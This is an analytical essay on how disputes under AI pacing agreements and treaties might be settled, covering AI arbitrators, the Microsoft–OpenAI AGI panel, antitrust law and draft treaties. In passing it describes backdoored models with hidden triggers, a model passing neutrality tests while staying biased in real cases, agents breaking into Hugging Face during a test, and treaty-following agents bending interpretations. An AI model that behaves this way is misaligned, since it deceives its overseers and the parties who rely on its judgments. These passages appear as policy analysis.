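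The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. Of the other 11, it switched ten to the company and one to the customer, leaving the customer with five wins in total. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1 percent of the time. The newer version put a heavier burden of proof on the customer. In one case, somebody had charged about 60 dollars to a card that had been inactive for years, and the exchange had no evidence that the customer had authorised the charge. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer, but Opus 4.8 ruled for the exchange because the customer had not proved fraud.

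The experiment shows that a company could gain an advantage by naming a particular model in its contracts, and that an update could take the advantage away. It does not show which model was right, and small consumer claims are very different from a dispute over a pacing agreement. The experimenters suggest using a panel of models to average out their leanings, but this would not help much if most of the panel leaned the same way. A majority vote among the three models in the experiment would have given the customer between four and seven wins, at most half as many as Opus 4.7 gave.

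American courts might also refuse to enforce an award that a model made alone. Evans (2026) argues in *The Silicon Arbiter* that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 assumes human arbitrators, because the word "arbitrator" meant a person at the time. The Act also lets a court cancel an award if an arbitrator was corrupt or biased, which Evans thinks makes little sense for a machine. The law professor Imre Szalai disagrees. He argues that Congress wanted to let businesses choose how they settle disputes, and that this should include AI.

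Evans accepts that the parties could still make a binding contract to accept a model's decision, just as they could agree to toss a coin. The winner would have to sue for breach of contract, without the Act's easier route to enforcement. A human arbitrator who uses AI but makes the decision avoids the problem. French law already requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be human. Governments would have fewer legal difficulties because they could agree to whatever terms they liked in a treaty, but they would still need a model they both trusted.

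### Whether either side's model could be neutral

Arbitration institutions usually choose a presiding arbitrator from a country that has no part in the dispute. An AI arbitrator would be hard to choose this way, because most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies. In a dispute between those two governments, or between two frontier developers, one side or a company from its country would probably have built any model good enough to decide the case.

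Suppose Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking a pacing agreement and proposed Claude as the arbitrator. OpenAI could not rule out that Anthropic had trained Claude to favour Anthropic. In 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that they could train a model to behave normally until a particular cue appeared in its input, and that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Anthropic could also test its arguments thousands of times on private copies of Claude and submit the version that won most often.

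A model that anyone can download would put the two sides on more equal terms, because both could test their arguments on it before the hearing. If they first agreed on the version and the instructions, they could also predict roughly how it would rule, and might settle without a hearing, much as clear law can help governments agree on a border. But they couldn't learn everything the developer trained the model to do just by having a copy. The US and China would each have good reason not to let a model from the other country decide whether that country had broken a treaty.

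The parties could test a model by giving it old cases twice, with the names and nationalities swapped the second time. If it is neutral, the side with the better case should win both times. However, a model that could tell tests from real disputes might pass the tests and still be biased in real disputes.

In a more promising arrangement, each side would choose a model, and the two sides would jointly choose a human arbitrator to make the final decision and sign the award. If the models disagreed, the arbitrator could compare their reasoning to see which points to examine. If they agreed, the losing side would have trouble blaming the other side's model, because its own model had reached the same conclusion.

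## Disputes among AI developers: what happens now and what has been proposed

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to let independent experts check whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Billions of dollars could depend on the answer. The companies dropped the arrangement six months later, apparently before the experts had heard a case. It is still the clearest attempt by two AI companies to have outsiders decide an important question between them.

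### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI panel

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received a license only to technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that is hard to apply in a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a news report that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

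OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but the panel had to verify it. Several of Microsoft's rights depended on the result:

| Microsoft's right | If the panel verified AGI | If it did not |
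|---|---|---|
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Ended | Continued |
| Exclusive rights, including sales through its Azure cloud | Ended | Continued |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | Ended | Continued through 2030 |
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Continued through 2032 | Continued through 2032 |

The process was expert determination rather than arbitration, because the panel had one question to answer and could not order anyone to do anything. In its announcement, OpenAI did not name the experts or explain who would choose them. If the contract still used the test of $100 billion in profits, accountants might have been better qualified than AI researchers to apply it.

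In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. On 27 April they replaced both with fixed terms. Microsoft announced that OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a maximum total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

Microsoft said the change would bring certainty and predictability. The old terms were risky for both companies. The panel could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft early, or OpenAI might have had to keep paying for as long as nobody verified AGI. Suppose OpenAI owed $4 billion a year and the panel would end the payments after either two years or five. OpenAI would then pay a total of $8 billion or $20 billion. If both companies thought these outcomes equally likely, a fixed total of $14 billion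 would be worth the same to them on average, without the risk or the cost of a dispute.

A fixed sum is harder to agree on if the companies expect different results. If OpenAI thought an early finding was 80 percent likely, it would expect to pay 10.4 billion. If Microsoft thought it was only 20 percent likely, it would expect to receive 17.6 billion. They could then settle only by adding something else to the deal. The April agreement also gave each side other things it wanted. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue.

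The episode shows that two large AI companies were willing to promise to accept a finding, but not whether the loser would have done so. The companies were also partners, and Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, which would have made a loss less damaging. They handled their most visible disagreement of that period without outsiders. In February, OpenAI agreed that Amazon's cloud would distribute its platform for AI agents. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft hinted it might challenge the deal but never sued. The April terms allowed such deals.

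Fixed dates are harder to dispute than a word like "AGI", and a numerical limit on computing power would likewise be harder to dispute than a ban on "unsafe" training. But a fixed date stays the same whatever a model turns out to be able to do, and adjusting to those capabilities may be the whole reason for a pacing agreement.

### Lawsuits and accusations

Other AI disputes have mostly gone to court or never entered a formal process. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its charitable purpose. In January 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that a jury should hear the case. Musk relied largely on what the founders had told one another rather than on a contract with an arbitration clause.

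American developers have also accused Chinese developers of copying their models by training on the models' answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had done this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic responded by trying to detect and block such accounts. China belongs to the New York Convention, so an arbitral award might be easier to enforce there than an American judgment. But Anthropic would first have to prove who had opened the accounts and that they had agreed to arbitrate.

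Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed about what the terms of a contract should be. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts the next month. A judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related order while it considered the case. An arbitrator could not have blocked the measures or suspended the order without the government's consent.

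### Promises to slow down

In mid-2026 Anthropic's research institute said it would expect the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

Pressure to slow AI development grew in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace their progress to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

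On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, replied "Dario is right", which is an endorsement but not a promise. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of the plan within hours.

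If Anthropic or OpenAI broke its promise about evaluators, the evaluators could report it but could not order the company to comply. A rival could not demand compensation, because the companies made their promises to the public, not to each other. The most likely consequences would be bad publicity and perhaps an investigation by a regulator that thought the company had misled its customers.

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes the first step, which binds the company making the promise, from the other two, which would also bind its competitors. The article finds the first more credible because it requires Anthropic to give up some money, secrecy and freedom to manage. But the limits on pace would come in the later steps, where developers would most need someone to settle their disputes.

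On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If Congress passed such a law, regulators and courts would presumably decide who had broken it. Until then, Anthropic decides for itself how long to wait, and it could start training sooner without breaching a contract.

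### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

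The Accord calls on each company to set up four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

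None of these restricts how fast a company may advance, so the Accord is not a pacing agreement. A company's own auditor and directors would decide whether it had kept its word. National Law Review points out that the Accord contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and does not define who counts as an independent auditor. It does not require companies to publish the audits, so rivals might never learn of a breach.

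Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises his terms to the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also said that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would work. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the Accord leaves open whether its steps could become law. If the signatories wrote more precise standards, an arbitrator could at least apply them.

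### Why a pacing agreement might be illegal

American antitrust law is a serious obstacle to anything stronger. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to restrict output are usually in this group, and a promise by rival developers to release fewer models, or to delay releasing them, could look like one.

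Courts may not accept safety as a defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks judges might be more sympathetic to an agreement that prevents a catastrophe, but that a company's lawyers would still have good reason to advise against signing one.

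An earlier and longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), compares four schemes for organising a pause, all proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023. In each scheme, if a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, its developer and possibly others stop some of their work. The table adds what an arbitrator could do under each scheme.

| Design | Antitrust risk | What an arbitrator could enforce |
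|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low | Nothing, because nobody has made a binding promise |
| The developers sign a contract to pause | High | The contract |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Lower than for a joint contract, but still real | Each developer's contract with the auditor |
| A law requires pauses | Little or none for obeying the law | Whatever the law leaves to arbitrators |

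A pause is more likely to hold if developers promise to notify one another, allow verification and accept penalties, but these terms also help to prove that they made an agreement restricting competition. An arbitration clause would be especially clear evidence, because companies usually include one only when they have made commitments to each other.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of coordinating to slow AI development. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the subscribers say the coordination began in July and reduces the value of their subscriptions.

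The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed with each other to slow down. It would probably be legal for each company to decide on its own to slow down after reading the others' public statements. If they did agree illegally, the damages could be high, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year, their losses would total $1.2 billion, and the defendants would owe $3.6 billion.

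Other antitrust lawyers think the companies have a reasonable defence. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. He thinks the law protects such agreements as "ancillary restraints", limits that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the developers have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have stressed joint safety protocols and treated any delay as a side effect.

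The law firm Holland & Knight similarly advises that courts would view companies more favorably if they invested together in safety research but set their own timetables. That would reduce the legal risk by removing the promise that an arbitrator would enforce.

### Would a neutral decision-maker or the government solve this?

A neutral auditor would help somewhat. Felstead argues that independent, objective tests could persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. But an arrangement that obliges one developer to stop work when another fails a test still restricts competition, even if the auditor is neutral.

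The same reasoning suggests that arbitrators would be easier to defend if they only checked whether a developer had exceeded a fixed limit. Arbitrators were free to set a price for Samsung and InterDigital, but a panel with similar freedom to set next year's limit on AI progress would look much more like a cartel manager.

Arbitration also cannot bind people who never agreed to it, such as subscribers or US state attorneys general. A developer that lost could ask a court not to enforce the award, arguing that the pacing agreement was illegal. The New York Convention lets courts refuse to enforce awards that conflict with public policy. In 1985 the US Supreme Court allowed arbitrators to decide antitrust claims in an international dispute, but only on the understanding that courts could review the award at the enforcement stage. A reluctant developer could therefore use antitrust law to escape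 the agreement just when it began to restrict what the developer could do.

Government support helps more, depending on its form. The president's signature on the Accord does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval could not make the scheme legal, because Congress had not empowered them to grant an exemption.

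Official guidance would reduce the uncertainty. Felstead suggested in Lawfare that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announce that they would judge sincere safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They asked the public for advice on new ones in February 2026 but had not issued any by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*. Even favourable guidelines would not stop customers or states from suing.

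A law requiring developers to pause would largely solve the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its rivals. Congress could instead exempt approved pacing agreements. Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", a way to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work on safety. That is true of evaluators and internal controls, but a binding limit on several developers is much riskier without an exemption or a law.

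### The case for regulators and courts

Many critics do not want private companies to settle the pace of AI among themselves, with or without an arbitrator. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would help established developers because new ones could not afford to comply with the rules. It also quotes Amodei's view that regulation is the most effective way to set the pace, since it covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily.

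Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors. Supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks evaluators without this power would end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. The evaluators would sit beside much better-paid employees and might hope to join them. An arbitrator who depends on a few AI companies for work could have a similar reason not to upset them, though a balanced panel would at least have to consider both sides of a dispute.

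The strongest reason to prefer a regulator is that two developers can agree on something that is bad for everybody else. In a private arbitration, Anthropic and OpenAI could settle a dispute by letting each other train a dangerous model. Neither would have a reason to appeal, and the public might never find out. The European Commission dealt with a similar agreement among car makers, who had worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic reports that they paid about a billion dollars in fines.

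Courts have some of the same advantages as regulators. They can hear a case without the defendant's consent, order outsiders to give evidence, and fine or jail people who disobey. Their hearings are normally public, higher courts can correct their mistakes, and their decisions guide other companies. Il Foglio proposes relying partly on courts by making developers fully liable for harm from careless releases, along with rules on secure testing and accident reporting.

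Judges would need a law or contract to apply, and American law does not yet set a general limit on the pace of AI progress. Liability also works best after someone has suffered a harm that a company can pay for. For a disputed training run, a standing panel of arbitrators could act faster than most courts, and could protect secrets with something like the secured facility that IBM and Fujitsu used. A law could also combine government regulation with arbitration, as American pesticide law has done since 1978. A company can rely on safety data that a rival gave the government if it offers to pay for them, and binding arbitration sets the price if the companies cannot agree. The government still decides whether the pesticide may go on sale. Congress could likewise let a regulator set limits on AI training and leave arbitrators to decide what developers owe one another for shared safety tests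 or a mistaken accusation.

### An illustrative arbitration clause

Suppose Congress authorised a pacing agreement and several developers signed one. The invented terms below illustrate what its arbitration clause would have to specify.

| Subject | Illustrative term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | At most 100 million chip-hours to train one model in any six months | Gives the arbitrators a number to check |
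| Complaints | Any signatory may complain if it deposits 50 million dollars | Discourages false accusations |
| The panel | Three people appointed jointly in advance, with an outside institution to fill vacancies | Stops a party from blocking the case |
| Evidence | Neutral engineers inspect the records, and a developer that refuses loses on that point | Protects secrets without rewarding silence |
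| Deadlines | A temporary order within three days and an award within 30 | Allows a ruling before the training run ends |
| Remedies | A pause of up to 90 days and payment of up to 2 billion dollars, but no transfer of models | Limits what the loser can lose |
| Publicity | A regulator may attend, and the panel publishes the award without trade secrets | Protects people outside the agreement |
| Leaving | Six months' notice, with pending cases unaffected | Stops a developer from escaping an award |

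In a hypothetical case, one signatory suspects another of using 130 million chip-hours and complains on 1 March. By 4 March the panel orders the accused developer to preserve its records and stop adding chips to the run. The engineers inspect the records and find 118 million chip-hours, plus another 9 million that the developer calls a separate experiment. The arbitrators can find a breach without deciding whether the experiment was separate, but that question could affect the penalty. On 31 March they order a 90-day pause, which ends on 29 June.

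The notice period for leaving has to be longer than the case and the pause together. If the accused developer gave six months' notice on the day of the complaint, 1 March, it would remain bound until 1 September. If it had to give only two months' notice, it could leave on 1 May and ignore the rest of the pause, unless the clause kept the award in force after it left.

Competitors that never signed would be harder to deal with. The developers would probably insist on dropping the limit if an outsider, such as a Chinese company or a new American one, trained a larger model. The panel would have to decide whether that had happened, without any right to inspect the outsider's records. If it accepted weak evidence, a rumour could end the agreement. If it demanded proof, the signatories could fall months behind before the panel lifted the limit, and a developer that expected this might refuse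 to sign.

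## Proposals for settling disputes between governments under an AI agreement

A pacing agreement between companies binds only the developers that sign it. A treaty could reach the others, because each government would have to control all the companies on its territory. Governments have not agreed on such a treaty, but researchers have published drafts and proposals that differ on who would decide whether a government had cheated.

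To compare the proposals, suppose the United States and China have joined a treaty that forbids training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. American satellites detect heat from an undeclared building in western China. The US government believes that 2,000 chips, each as fast as Nvidia's H100, began a training run there on 1 June. At half their top speed, the chips would pass the limit in just under 12 days. On 3 June the United States accuses China, which replies that the building holds ordinary web servers.

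### A council of two rivals

The limit of 10²⁴ comes from the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think that AI developers are not on course to make such systems safe.

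The draft agreement requires members to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach the training limit. This rule would make the hypothetical case easier to decide, because inspectors who found 2,000 undeclared chips could prove a violation without working out what the chips had computed. Nobody would have to prove intent either, because the draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

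Article XI sets out what happens after an accusation:

1. The United States notifies China on 3 June and informs the Executive Council, which governs the agreement.
2. China must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, by 8 June.
3. If the explanation does not satisfy the United States, it can ask the Council to help settle the matter. The Council can ask its technical staff for documents and recommendations. It can also call an inspection, and China then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.
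4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, new restrictions or the surrender of AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions, or recommend that members take action themselves under Article XII.

If the Council called an inspection on 9 June, inspectors could enter by 10 June, about two days before the run passed the limit. They would be too late at a larger site, where a run on 10,000 chips would pass the limit in 56 hours. Scher and colleagues took the procedure partly from the Chemical Weapons Convention and cut its ten-day deadline for explanations to five days, which they say may still be too long.

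Passing the limit would not be an immediate catastrophe, though. The 2,000 chips would need 47 days to match the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. This comparison will become less reassuring each year, as better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. But if the United States were confident that this was the only hidden site, a tribunal might have weeks to decide.

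The draft does not provide for a tribunal. Scher and colleagues write that the Council's role is to adjudicate, but its first members would be the United States and China. In a dispute between them, the accuser and the accused would both judge the case, with no neutral member.

The draft doesn't stop an accused member from voting, so China could block a finding against itself whether the Council decides by consensus or by majority, since a majority of two members is two. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions but doesn't define the word or say whether finding a violation counts. Excluding the accused member would prevent China from blocking the finding but leave the United States as the only judge of its own complaint, so the Council needs at least one more member to decide against either country.

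The draft requires consensus for inspections, so China could refuse one by voting no. Countries outside the Council would have no vote, so if a suspicious building were in Brazil, the United States and China could find Brazil in violation and order it to give up its chips.

Scher and colleagues designed the Council this way because they think that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that neither is likely to join one that goes against its security interests. They also expect each to trust its own intelligence more than anyone else's findings. The technical staff would have to pass everything they learned to both governments, unfiltered. Both governments would therefore have much the same evidence in a dispute, although the draft does not require either to reveal what its own spies had found.

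The Council could agree when a violation was small or accidental, as the American and Soviet commissioners did over missile-silo shelters. In a serious dispute between its two founders, it would probably fail to reach a decision.

### Acting without a decision

Under the draft, the United States could still act if China blocked a finding. Article XII allows any member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project to take, without the Council's permission, what the draft calls protective actions. These include sabotaging the project by computer, seizing chips, and bombing a data centre.

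Under the article, the action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, say what would make it stop, and stop once the threat is over. It may not annex territory or try to change the other country's government. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

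A neutral judge would be most useful for deciding whether an action met the required conditions. The draft has the Council decide this after the action has taken place. If American aircraft destroyed the building and rescuers found only web servers, China could complain that the attack was unjustified. The United States could then block a finding against it, as China had blocked the inspection.

Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for the Council before using force. That seems optimistic in a dispute between the Council's two members, since the accuser would already know that the accused could block a ruling. They also argue that spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent, and that governments would defend themselves whatever a treaty said. They base the right to act early on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article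 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run, however dangerous, is an armed attack.

Their examples of earlier protective actions include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking a Chinese or American data centre would be far more dangerous, so the threat might deter smaller countries but not China and the United States, the two countries that matter most.

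### Majority votes in an earlier draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same Articles XI and XII. The main difference is who sits on the Council and how it votes.

| Question | Book draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the Council? | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, with room for others |
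| What does an inspection need? | A majority of the Council, or eight votes | Consensus |
| What does a finding of violation need? | A majority | Consensus, on the most natural reading |
| Who reviews a protective action? | The Council, by majority, which reports to all members | The Council, probably by consensus |
| Who must accept an amendment? | Every member of the treaty | Every member of the Council |

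Under the book draft, China alone could not stop the inspection. The United States would need seven other votes, and Russia's vote against would count no more than an elected member's. This differs greatly from the Security Council, where China and Russia each have a veto. After a vote, China would have 24 hours to open the building.

Both drafts require the inspected government to approve the inspectors, so an accused government could still delay an inspection by rejecting them. The treaty's staff would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent most arguments, provided a government could not remove everyone from the list once it was under suspicion.

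Majority voting would make the Council likely to reach a decision, but it would not make that decision neutral. The Council's members would be governments with allies, trading partners and AI companies, and they could trade votes on an inspection for favours elsewhere. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, which makes it harder for governments to protect a friend. If the book draft used this rule, China would need 12 of the 15 votes to keep inspectors out.

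China might still refuse to let inspectors in. It rejected the South China Sea award even though the five arbitrators were unanimous, and a vote of eight governments to seven would be easier to dismiss. The later draft therefore gives up the power to outvote a great power, which might well defy the result anyway, to improve the chance that both great powers join. One possible compromise is a neutral panel that decides only whether a site contains undeclared chips. No government could block that finding, but each could keep its say over penalties.

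### A call for binding arbitration

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a paper with strong Chinese participation, asks for something closer to arbitration. It calls for a system centred on the United Nations and says that existing ways of resolving AI disputes lack authority and are too slow. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI developer MiniMax.

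The World Internet Conference report proposes international procedures for mediation and arbitration, with "binding channels" open to governments, companies, researchers and the public. A table of recommendations adds that these channels should be efficient, impartial and enforceable. Since mediators cannot impose terms, binding decisions would have to come mostly from the arbitrators. The report does not explain who would appoint them, what rules they would apply, or whether a government could refuse to take part.

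The proposal cites two models. The first is the World Trade Organization's dispute system, where a losing government can currently suspend a ruling by appealing it. The second is the York–Antwerp Rules, which are standard terms for shipping contracts. Under these rules, if a captain throws some cargo overboard to save the ship, the owners of the ship and of the surviving cargo share the loss in proportion to the value of their saved property.

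The shipping rules could help with a false alarm, though not with finding a secret training run. Suppose China switched off the building for a month to let inspectors in, and they found only web servers. The treaty's members could share the cost in proportion to the size of their own AI industries, since all of them gained some reassurance. China would then have less reason to refuse an inspection, and an arbitrator could settle the amount without affecting anyone's security.

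The proposal lacks some of the terms needed to apply it to the suspected run. If both governments had agreed in advance that three jointly chosen arbitrators must give an award within 30 days, the arbitrators would rule by 3 July. Without a temporary order to stop, the chips would by then have done about 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, fewer than DeepSeek-R1 required. A month's delay would therefore be tolerable at this site. The arbitrators could decide the case without either government's vote, whereas a council of the two governments could not. But China would have had to give up its veto when it signed, and no government has yet offered to do that for an AI treaty.

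### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another proposal is meant to stop a violation before anyone has to judge it. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that governments deploy AI agents that obey their instructions except when doing so would breach a particular treaty. If a Chinese official told such an agent to start the suspected run, it would refuse.

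This could make a treaty easier to accept, because governments would not need to watch everything each other's agents did. They would still have to check that the agents had the restriction. The official could also give the job to human engineers, or to an agent without the restriction. The article covers only agents that governments deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later work.

The agent would have to interpret the treaty each time it received an instruction. Suppose the official told it to train two models with 6 × 10²³ calculations each and then merge them. The agent could count this as two runs below the limit or one run above it. By default it would apply the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which words take their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Lawyers who apply those rules often disagree, and a Chinese agent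 and an American one might too.

*Treaty-Following AI* warns that an agent loyal to its government might choose the treaty reading that suits it, or assume unlikely facts that make an action look legal. The reasoning the agent displays may also differ from the process that produced its answer. In response, the governments could test the agents on many sample cases until they accept the results, even if they can't see exactly how the agents reached them. People assess human judges in a similar way, by whether they decide similar cases the same way.

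The article also considers giving the treaty its own rules of interpretation and an arbitral or judicial body. Arbitrators could then decide whether merged models count as one run, and the governments could add the ruling to the text that all their agents follow. The agents would then refuse to evade the treaty this way, without any government having to choose to comply. This would improve on ordinary awards, but only while each government kept using those agents.

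An agent might also reason that treaties bind only states and therefore don't bind it. The treaty could close this loophole by naming the agents it covers. *Treaty-Following AI* also argues that an agent's actions should legally count as those of the state that deployed it. The law already holds a state responsible for officials who exceed their instructions. If an agent had started the run by itself, China would still be responsible, though other governments would first have to discover the run. The article concedes that discovery could take a long time when a violation happens inside a state's own networks.

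### Leaving the agreement

China could also respond to the accusation by leaving the treaty. Under the later draft, a member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. If China gave notice on 8 June, the treaty would bind it until the following June. During that time, it would have to send its large groups of AI chips to places that the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face protective actions.

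A government that left the agreement in order to race would be unlikely to hand over its chips first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could each install a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, use chips that need regular approval from several countries, or keep important data centres in third countries. A government that broke its promise could then lose the use of valuable chips or data centres. These measures would also give each government a way to hurt the other during an unrelated dispute.

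Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting members withdraw with only four months' notice. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and worries that a country outside the treaty could suddenly buy enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

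With four months' notice, China could leave the treaty by 8 October. A panel with a 30-day deadline would finish well before then, but an international arbitration of ordinary length would not. The treaty would therefore have to protect pending cases and awards from a withdrawal, as the developers' clause does.

Another problem is that the phrase "if it decides" lets each government judge for itself whether it faces an emergency, much as the old vital-interests reservation did. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some governments, including the United States, still consider North Korea bound by it. Finke discusses this dispute but leaves open how members should handle a withdrawal they consider improper. An arbitrator could decide whether the claimed events had happened and were related to AI, but few governments would let an arbitrator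 decide how serious the events were.

Most of Finke's paper is about how the limits should end once AI is safer. Finke examined eight comparable arrangements, most of them on weapons or the environment, and found that none specifies conditions that would end it entirely. Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions must deal with AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it.

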